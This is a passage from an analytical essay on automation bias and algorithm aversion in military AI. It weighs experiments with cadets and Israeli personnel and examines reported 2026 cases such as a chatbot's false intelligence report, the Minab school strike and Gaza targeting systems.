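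Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a more recent contest that used current human forecasts. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than any single AI system.

These results are good evidence that AI can forecast political events, but the leading systems do much more than answer a single prompt. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one that breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A chatbot that an armed force buys for its report database would not necessarily do these things.

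## Do military users follow AI advice too much or too little?

Military users sometimes follow AI advice too much and sometimes too little, and experiments have not shown which mistake is more common. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong advice from an AI system about one time in twelve, less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a simulated strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from a human intelligence officer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study measured how often people accepted wrong advice, while the second measured how readily they approved a strike, whether or not the advice was right.

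### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simplified military task. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

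After participants answered, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave a second opinion, and participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the team member either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, however well tested the team member was said to be.

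Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Whether that is too much or too little depends on the standard. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing should accept a well-tested system's advice whenever it differs from their own answer, which would mean changing about half of all answers. By that standard, participants followed the advice too little. But the advice was no better than a coin toss, so they had nothing to gain from following it. Participants could not know this, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds.

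### Is a little knowledge of AI worse than none?

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people's reliance on AI would depend on how much they know about it. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it. People who know a little would overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. People who know a lot would understand its strengths and limits, so their reliance would level off at roughly what the system's abilities justify.

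To test this, the researchers scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined two quiz questions, how much people had heard or read about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI products. They then estimated how likely people with different scores were to change their answer after advice from the algorithm.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
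|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Combined score** | **20%** | **25%** | **16%** |

Reliance rises and then falls, as predicted, but the fall is less certain than the table suggests. Going by the published coefficients, the 16% in the last row applies to a person with a combined score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The model also contains a squared term, which forces the curve to bend back down after its peak, so it could not have shown reliance levelling off even if that is what happened.

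A bigger problem is that the curve counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how easily the advice swayed people rather than how often they relied on it wrongly. An additional analysis of participants who had done badly in the practice rounds compared changes that corrected an error with changes that introduced one. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes were corrections, as expected if people guess and then follow random advice. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people decide when to follow its advice, although people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways.

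Participants' confidence in themselves also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This difference is reasonable, since people who are good at a task need less help, but it means that a study of beginners may overestimate how readily experienced analysts would change their answers.

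### Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers thought cadets might rely on AI too much because modern warfare demands fast decisions, or might avoid overreliance because West Point teaches them about AI and its limits. Defense One (2026) described the first idea as a hypothesis about the pressures of battle. The experiment could hardly test that, since the cadets were completing a survey for course bonus points, typically in 12 minutes.

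The main result concerns the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of the rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

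The two pairs of percentages differ because they have different denominators. Each participant had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about four rounds out of nine. For 236 cadets, that is about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The 3.9% is therefore a share of nearly all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The AI was wrong in about half of them, so counting only those rounds roughly doubles the error rate. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of 870 such rounds, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

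These figures still include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed, so the AI could not have misled them. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians), cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in roughly 10% of the rounds where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and civilians did so in about a third. The true figures depend on how much the time limit reduced the accuracy of first answers, but the cadets' advantage over civilians is probably larger than in the published percentages.

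The cadets' lead over the civilians is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets. The model's estimated error rate is between 4.4% and 12.1% for cadets and between 15.0% and 21.3% for civilians.

The cause of the difference is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it was military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. There are at least three other possible explanations. First, the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who know the answer are harder to mislead. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment will not remove all of the difference in skill. Second, the cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Third, the civilians took part in 2022, three years before the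 cadets. In between, chatbots that make fluent mistakes came into everyday use, which may have taught many young people to be more careful.

Kahn and colleagues consider the samples comparable because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer but less convincing for the decision to accept an algorithm's advice, which the study measured. A survey of American students in the same year would have separated the effect of West Point from that of those three years. Comparing first-year and final-year cadets would also have done this, if West Point's training makes the difference.

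The predicted curve does not explain the result well either. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and the researchers argue that this puts cadets further along the curve, towards appropriate reliance. But the curve in the first study's model peaks at about 0.42, so the average cadet would be among the people most likely to change an answer. This comparison is approximate because the two studies calculated the score slightly differently. Within the new study, AI background had no detectable effect on who followed wrong advice.

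### Cadets responded to a label that meant nothing

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers had described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Among the comparable civilians the description made practically no difference. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human hardly mattered to the cadets, with rates of 6.5% and 6.1%. (These rates are lower than those in the paper's summary table, which has cadets changing 14% of their answers and civilians 23%. Both sets of figures show cadets changing about two-fifths fewer.)

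Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in the "extensively tested" adviser as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. That would be true in an armed force with honest testing, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets had no way to tell, and they responded sensibly to what they had read. The finding shows that a statement about testing influences trained users, so an inflated statement from a supplier probably would too.

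### Why the figure for algorithm aversion is unusable

The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. It concludes that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that training does not seem to reduce it. If this were right, armed forces would need to worry less about automation bias and more about algorithm aversion.

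The cadets' 44.4% cannot be the share of rounds in which they rejected correct advice, as its label suggests. It equals 229 of the 516 rounds, and the AI was right in about half of the 516, or roughly 258. If cadets had rejected correct advice in 229 of those, their own first answers must have been wrong in almost 90% of them. Yet the same cadets got 77% right during practice, on a question with two possible answers.

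The figure must therefore include many rounds in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer, so there was no advice to reject. To measure aversion, the researchers would have to count only the rounds in which the AI was right and the cadet was wrong. There would be about 60 of these if cadets were as accurate as they were in practice. The paper gives no separate figure for them, so it provides no usable estimate of how often cadets ignored good advice. The automation bias result doesn't have this problem, because a participant who changes an answer to match the AI must have disagreed with it first.

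### Israeli personnel were readier to act on a human officer's information

The clearest evidence of aversion to AI advice comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using a detailed replica of a real AI system for selecting targets. The project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler), left open whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable.

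Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky does not say how large the gap was, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter in practice. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

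The experiment is valuable because it tested military personnel on a decision that armed forces actually make with AI. It also helps correct the assumption that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations, which Shereshevsky notes is common in legal and ethical writing and usually made without experimental evidence.

He adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias. But the study compared trust in AI with trust in human sources, so it could miss officers who trust both too much. Suppose officers approve 95% of strikes based on human information and 90% of those based on AI, and barely check either. They would count as averse to the algorithm in this study because they trust it less than a colleague, even though they were rubber-stamping its recommendations. To detect that, researchers would have to count the wrong recommendations the officers approved.

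### Greater caution at high stakes may not mean greater distrust

An officer should demand more certainty before approving a strike that could kill many civilians than before approving one on an empty field. This may be a simpler explanation for the results on collateral damage than the idea that high stakes make people distrust machines.

Suppose an officer thinks a human report is right 90% of the time and an AI report 80% of the time. For a strike with little risk to civilians, she wants to be at least 70% sure, so she approves it on either report. For a strike near a hospital, she wants to be 85% sure, so only the human report is good enough. She trusts the AI equally in both cases, but the higher threshold for the second strike leads her to treat the human and AI reports differently.

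Whether this officer is making a mistake depends on how reliable the two sources are. If the AI is right 80% of the time, as she believes, her caution is appropriate. If it is right 95% of the time and the human reports 90%, she is turning down the better source. The published accounts of the Israeli study do not compare participants' choices with a correct answer, so they show that participants preferred human information but not that they were wrong to.

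The same reasoning helps explain why cadets treated human and AI advice alike. They were identifying an aircraft in a survey, so slightly less trustworthy advice might have been good enough.

### Explanations can increase acceptance without improving judgement

The second finding from Israel concerns explainable AI, software that shows the user what its recommendation is based on. *Black Box Warfare* states in its abstract that such features reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations". Both effects are plausible, because if participants saw real evidence on the screen, they could assess the target rather than the reputation of the source, so it would matter less whether the source was a machine.

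But higher acceptance of a tool's advice does not prove that the tool is better. In an invented example, an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 | 70 |
| An explanation that makes everything sound convincing | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
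| An explanation that exposes weak evidence | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90 |

(A decision is correct if the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.)

Both explanations reduce aversion, because users accept more of the right advice. The convincing explanation would look better in a study that recorded only total acceptance, with 90 recommendations accepted compared with 74 for the other. But if the recommendations are targets, the convincing explanation triples the number of wrong strikes, from 6 to 18. The share of correct decisions doesn't reveal this increase either, because it rises slightly, from 70% to 74%.

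More information might also close the gap between two groups by making officers readier to act on the AI's recommendations, or by making them more critical of human reports. The first would increase the number of strikes and the second would reduce it, but Shereshevsky's summary does not distinguish between these explanations.

Explanations of AI output may help users in practice or mislead them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the best designs prompt users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a list of three source reports with their dates would help an analyst check a claim, but a paragraph that confidently restates the conclusion would not.

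### What officers say about trust is weaker evidence

Paul Lushenko studied American officers' attitudes toward AI in a 2025 conjoint experiment, which Kahn and colleagues cite. In this type of survey, participants judge several imaginary options whose features vary at random. For example, one AI system might act only with a human's approval and another without it. By averaging responses across many such descriptions, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

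Research suggests that soldiers are willing to use AI but cautious about it. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that US troops' willingness to work with AI depends on a combination of technical, operational and oversight conditions. Kahn and colleagues read Lushenko's research as showing that military people trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and supervise it.

This is useful for predicting which systems officers will welcome, but it is a poor guide to whether they will notice a wrong answer. The cadets were more sceptical than civilians about AI's accuracy, and they made fewer errors. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, whereas agreement led by about 27 points among civilians. But when Kahn and colleagues looked at individuals, an overall score for trust in AI did not predict who would follow wrong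 advice, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest link. Even so, officers who say in a survey that humans must always check the machine may not check it well themselves.

### Why the studies point in different directions

The studies differ in more than their participants.

| | Aircraft experiments | Strike experiments | Survey of officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify an aircraft, then reconsider | Approve or refuse a simulated strike | Judge descriptions of AI systems |
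| Stakes in the scenario | A wrong identification | Deaths, including those of civilians | Hypothetical military decisions |
| Time limit | 10 or 7 seconds | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Own answer before seeing the advice | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Did results depend on a known right answer? | Yes, for the cadet study's error rates | No | No |

The fourth row may matter most for intelligence work. Participants in the aircraft task had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, so following wrong advice meant giving up an answer they had chosen seconds earlier. Most people are reluctant to do that, so the task was likely to produce low rates of automation bias, though civilians still made the error often. Participants in the strike experiments began with information that someone or something else had supplied. An analyst who opens an AI summary before reading the reports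 does too, but she usually sees no image of civilian casualties to make her cautious.

Participants in the aircraft experiments also had less experience with the tool than users would have in real work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a tool that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After a translation program has been right two hundred times, few people will check it the next time. In the experiments, participants received at most ten pieces of advice and no feedback on whether it was right, so they had no chance to become complacent.

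Volume could have a similar effect. Shereshevsky illustrates how AI speeds up targeting by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. He worries that armies will attack far more lawful targets than before. But at that volume, aversion to AI advice also offers limited protection against mistakes. Suppose one target in ten is wrong in both cases, and officers approve nine in ten of the wrong targets from the human-led process but only half of those from the AI system. They would then approve 9 wrong targets a year from the human-led process and about 900 from the AI system.

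Someone who has to decide on 50 targets a day may not stay suspicious of AI advice for long. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites press investigations that reported human checks of less than a minute, and suggests that pressure to approve targets and analyst fatigue are likely reasons, alongside automation bias. People who show real aversion to AI advice in an experiment, when they have time to think about a single strike and no quota to meet, may behave differently on a long shift.

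### Nobody has tested weeks of work on conflicting reports

Participants in these experiments chose between two answers or judged a proposal, which is unlike the work of an analyst who has to explain who fired the rockets at the fuel depot. She reads reports that contradict each other, decides which source to believe, and writes an assessment with a probability and a level of confidence. She may never explicitly accept or reject the AI's advice. Instead, she may reuse a phrase from a summary in her draft, or never open a report because the tool ranked it 40th.

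Overlooking that report would also be automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure such omissions, because participants could reconsider their answers only after receiving advice. This gap is serious for intelligence work because search and summary tools influence what analysts see far more often than they recommend conclusions.

The experiments are also limited by their length, because a 12-minute survey can't show how an analyst's reliance on a tool changes over several weeks. She might learn that the tool is good with place names and bad with informants' doubts, and rely on it accordingly. She might also stop checking it.

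Until someone runs such a study, it is safer to assume that an armed force could have both problems. Analysts may accept an AI tool's labels and summaries too readily, because each one seems minor and most are right. The officer who approves the strike may be wary of AI, as the Israeli participants were, but that wariness can only affect the decision if the officer knows which information came from AI. If the analyst does not report that software labelled the truck as a rocket launcher, the officer will trust the label as a human colleague's judgement.

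## What do wrong strikes and missed warnings show about AI-supported intelligence?

In the best-documented cases from 2026, a false statement came from an old database or a chatbot, and people passed it on because it reached them in the usual format. In Gaza, by contrast, commanders reportedly knew about the errors and accepted them. By early December 2026, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry into the deadliest of the 2026 cases, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

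### A chatbot's mistake reached commanders as an ordinary report

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship during the war with Iran that spring. An intelligence report had falsely claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with open sources and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were already airborne when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that its contents came from a chatbot, and stopped the operation,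 according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

This account comes from four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had made no official statement when the story appeared. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three senators later asked inspectors general to investigate this case and Minab, but the material they released does not independently confirm either failure.

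If CNN's sources are right, the AI output was wrong and the analyst's check failed to catch the error. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread an ambiguous entry. An analyst who opened the manifest would see if the cargo was invented, but might not be able to tell what a listed vacuum pump was for, since dairies and uranium enrichment plants both use them.

The formatting step may have done as much damage as the wrong answer. Commanders received a report that looked like any other and treated it as accurate, whereas a chatbot answer pasted into an email might have made someone ask where it came from. A later check caught the error, but perhaps only because boarding a Chinese ship is so risky that somebody looked again. A similar mistake about a minor smuggler might not have been caught. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

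### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Drop Site News reporters counted at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), while Iranian officials initially claimed between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

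The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong, although its government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Within days, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that two US officials thought American forces were probably responsible. According to WBOI, NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had reached the same conclusion. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence.

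The explanation of how it happened is less certain because it comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who told the Los Angeles Times that they could not share everything they knew.

| Stage | What reportedly went wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Site record | The site still counted as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls separated the school from the base by 2017 | Unnamed officials; commercial satellite images confirm the walls |
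| Correction | An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main database | A Bloomberg report from June |
| Target selection | The site went into the Maven system and emerged as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| Review of the intelligence | Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information | Unnamed officials; Palantir, Maven's maker, denies that its software was at fault |
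| Civilian-harm review | No specialist looked at the site | Unnamed officials |

The error therefore began in the data rather than with Maven. At least one person had noticed that the military compound had changed, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

### Did AI cause the strike?

Early reports suggested that the site had been on target lists for years and left AI's role unclear. The claim about target lists is now fairly well supported. The officials said the military had identified the site as a compound years earlier and never corrected the classification. But that classification was not a decision to bomb the site, which became a first-day target only during preparations for this war.

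The officials said that Maven recommended the site and that some staff at US Central Command relied on the system too much, but it remains unclear how Maven arrived at the recommendation and whether AI was involved. An AI model may have ranked the school highly. Or a simple filter, of the kind a spreadsheet can run, may have selected every facility that belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which was high on Central Command's list.

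Citing the *Washington Post*, Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven was running Claude, a language model from Anthropic, when it helped generate and prioritise targets in the war. His claim is about the campaign as a whole, so it does not show that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

Retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but that would tell us little about how carefully anyone checked the target, because an officer can approve a target without having seen a recent picture.

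A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. This is compatible with what the officials said, because software can work as its contract specifies and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it checks something it doesn't.

Palantir has since built a function into Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. It might have flagged the school too if it had had access to the analyst's note or to recent imagery. But staff may start to treat any target without a flag as cleared, which would be automation bias.

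### The error was visible outside the database

Maven and the official record both identified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a reviewer would have needed another source to notice the mistake. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and Stewart and Ali found archived copies of the school's own website.

Civilian-harm specialists might have looked for such things, since their work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials said the team had also been deliberately kept out of planning. Its review was customary but not required, and it's unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

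The officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, so in principle staff regained some of the lost time.

At 15 minutes per target, checking recent imagery for 1,000 targets would take 250 working hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and imagery analysts are scarce on the eve of a war. Still, the estimate suggests that a large headquarters could have done a basic check, and that it lacked time partly because of how it chose to use the time the software had saved.

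UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

### An inquiry that is nearly finished and still ongoing

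Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a version of the same story from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the probe's final phase had not begun. But in September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The officials may have meant a separate review, or the investigators may have established the facts but not yet examined the causes.

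Hegseth's advisers then told staff that they intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, officials had still not explained the reasons for the strike, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a summary of *The Atlantic*'s reporting by the Russian news site 72news.ru.

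A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon could delay that deadline for as long as it calls the investigation ongoing. A subpoena may work better. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to issue subpoenas, from 3 January 2027.

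The September hearing in Washington covered military AI and human rights in general, according to its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), so it was not a substitute for the inquiry. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials' accounts of Minab fit that warning, but only the people who selected and approved the target can explain what they checked.

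### In Gaza, commanders reportedly knew the error rate

Israel has used at least two AI-supported systems to find targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender reportedly lists people. The Israeli military confirmed in 2023 that it used Gospel. It said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification, but analysts who approved every recommendation would also produce a complete match.

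Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked up to 37,000 as suspects. The army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% were right. It then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the evidence for each name.

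One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a mistake only if the target was not a man, so it would miss a case in which a suspect had given his phone to his brother.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, reported by *The Guardian* the following year, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that had helped find new suspects by comparing people with known militants. The officer also said that humans made the decisions. Even if the military required independent checks, officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on them. Without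 records, outsiders can't tell how common such short checks were.

If Abraham's sources are right, commanders knew that about one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong and decided to accept that error rate. If the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. Israeli personnel showed an aversion to AI advice in an experiment, but such aversion could not have helped much against an instruction to approve the list.

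Reporting on the wider rules supports this reading. According to *The New York Times* in December 2024, an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods were lawful. Software still mattered, because without it the army would probably have had far fewer names to apply this permissive rule to.

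### Before 7 October, an analyst gave a warning

The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel. There is little evidence that reliance on automated analysis caused the intelligence failure, although many critics have blamed excessive faith in technology. The Israeli military's investigation, published in February 2025, put much of the blame on a long-held belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

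*The New York Times* reported in late 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before the October 7 attack. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas training exercise resembled the plan. A colonel dismissed her scenario as unrealistic. This looks like ordinary confirmation bias, which can occur with or without AI.

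*The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that some former officers thought the unit's emphasis on technology had weakened a culture in which analysts could take warnings directly to senior commanders. If they were right, the investment in AI may have contributed indirectly to the intelligence failure by making it harder for sceptical analysts to be heard. Their view does not show that an algorithm missed the attack. Hamas also disabled automated cameras and guns along the border, but that was a failure of defences and sensors, not of analysis.

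### A correct display in 1988 and a wrong one in 2003

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had worked and attributed the error largely to stress and the expectation of an attack. The crew may have misread the system's correct output, although people often cite the case as one in which humans rejected it.

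During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries made the opposite mistake. One shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. Less than two weeks later, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also criticised the system's criteria for classifying missiles and found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed.

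On the *Vincennes*, a second look at the display could have prevented the disaster. A Patriot operator could have checked the screen repeatedly and still seen the same false missile, because the classification itself was wrong. The Minab record was wrong in the same way. Adding another approval step may therefore catch misreadings of the display but miss errors in the information it shows, since every reviewer sees the same screen.

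### Why these cases give no error rate

The public usually hears about targeting errors when many people die or someone talks to a journalist. It rarely hears about errors that had no visible consequences or that software helped an analyst catch. US forces reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the Iran war, according to 72news.ru. If one target in 1,000 was wrong, there would be 13 wrong strikes, and if one in 100 was wrong, there would be 130. Nobody can tell from Minab alone which figure is closer.

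It is just as hard to know what would have happened without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that officers had used an outdated map to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

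No modern AI system chose that building, yet the failure closely resembles what officials have described at Minab. The school might therefore have been on the target list even without Maven. But a slower staff, striking fewer targets on the first day, might never have reached it.

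## What kind of human review do the findings call for?

The findings call for review that concentrates on contested answers and checks them against sources the AI tool did not use. Having a person approve everything the tool produces protects less than it appears to, because reviewers also make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and online volunteers rather than intelligence analysts.

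### Cheap predictions make human judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, make an economic case for keeping people involved. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. AI makes predictions easier to produce, which increases the demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. How much a machine can take over depends on the data and on whether someone can state the goal clearly in advance.

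| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Intelligence is in the bottom left because sensors and reports produce a lot of material that is hard to interpret and can become irrelevant when the situation changes. Many individual questions belong further to the right. For example, the staff investigating the rocket attack on the fuel depot has several hundred posts, but only two informants who claim to know where the rocket crew was.

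By this definition, answering "Who fired the rockets?" is prediction, because the answer exists but is missing, while deciding how sure the commander must be before firing back is judgement. The argument is therefore a good reason to let people choose the questions and decide which mistakes would be worst. It is a weaker reason to prefer a person's answer to a machine's, because poor data mislead people too. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that armed forces at war may lack clear judgement as well as good data.

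### A reviewer can make a good answer worse

Analysts tend to give too little weight to reports that contradict their view, so a reviewer may reject a correct answer from an AI tool. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how human intervention can do harm when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely.

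Medicine offers a closer comparison. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors with access to the model still scored well below the model alone, perhaps because they overruled it or did not know how to question it.

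Reviewers also accept wrong answers, and experience only partly prevents this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

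### People with AI beat people alone, but not the better of the two

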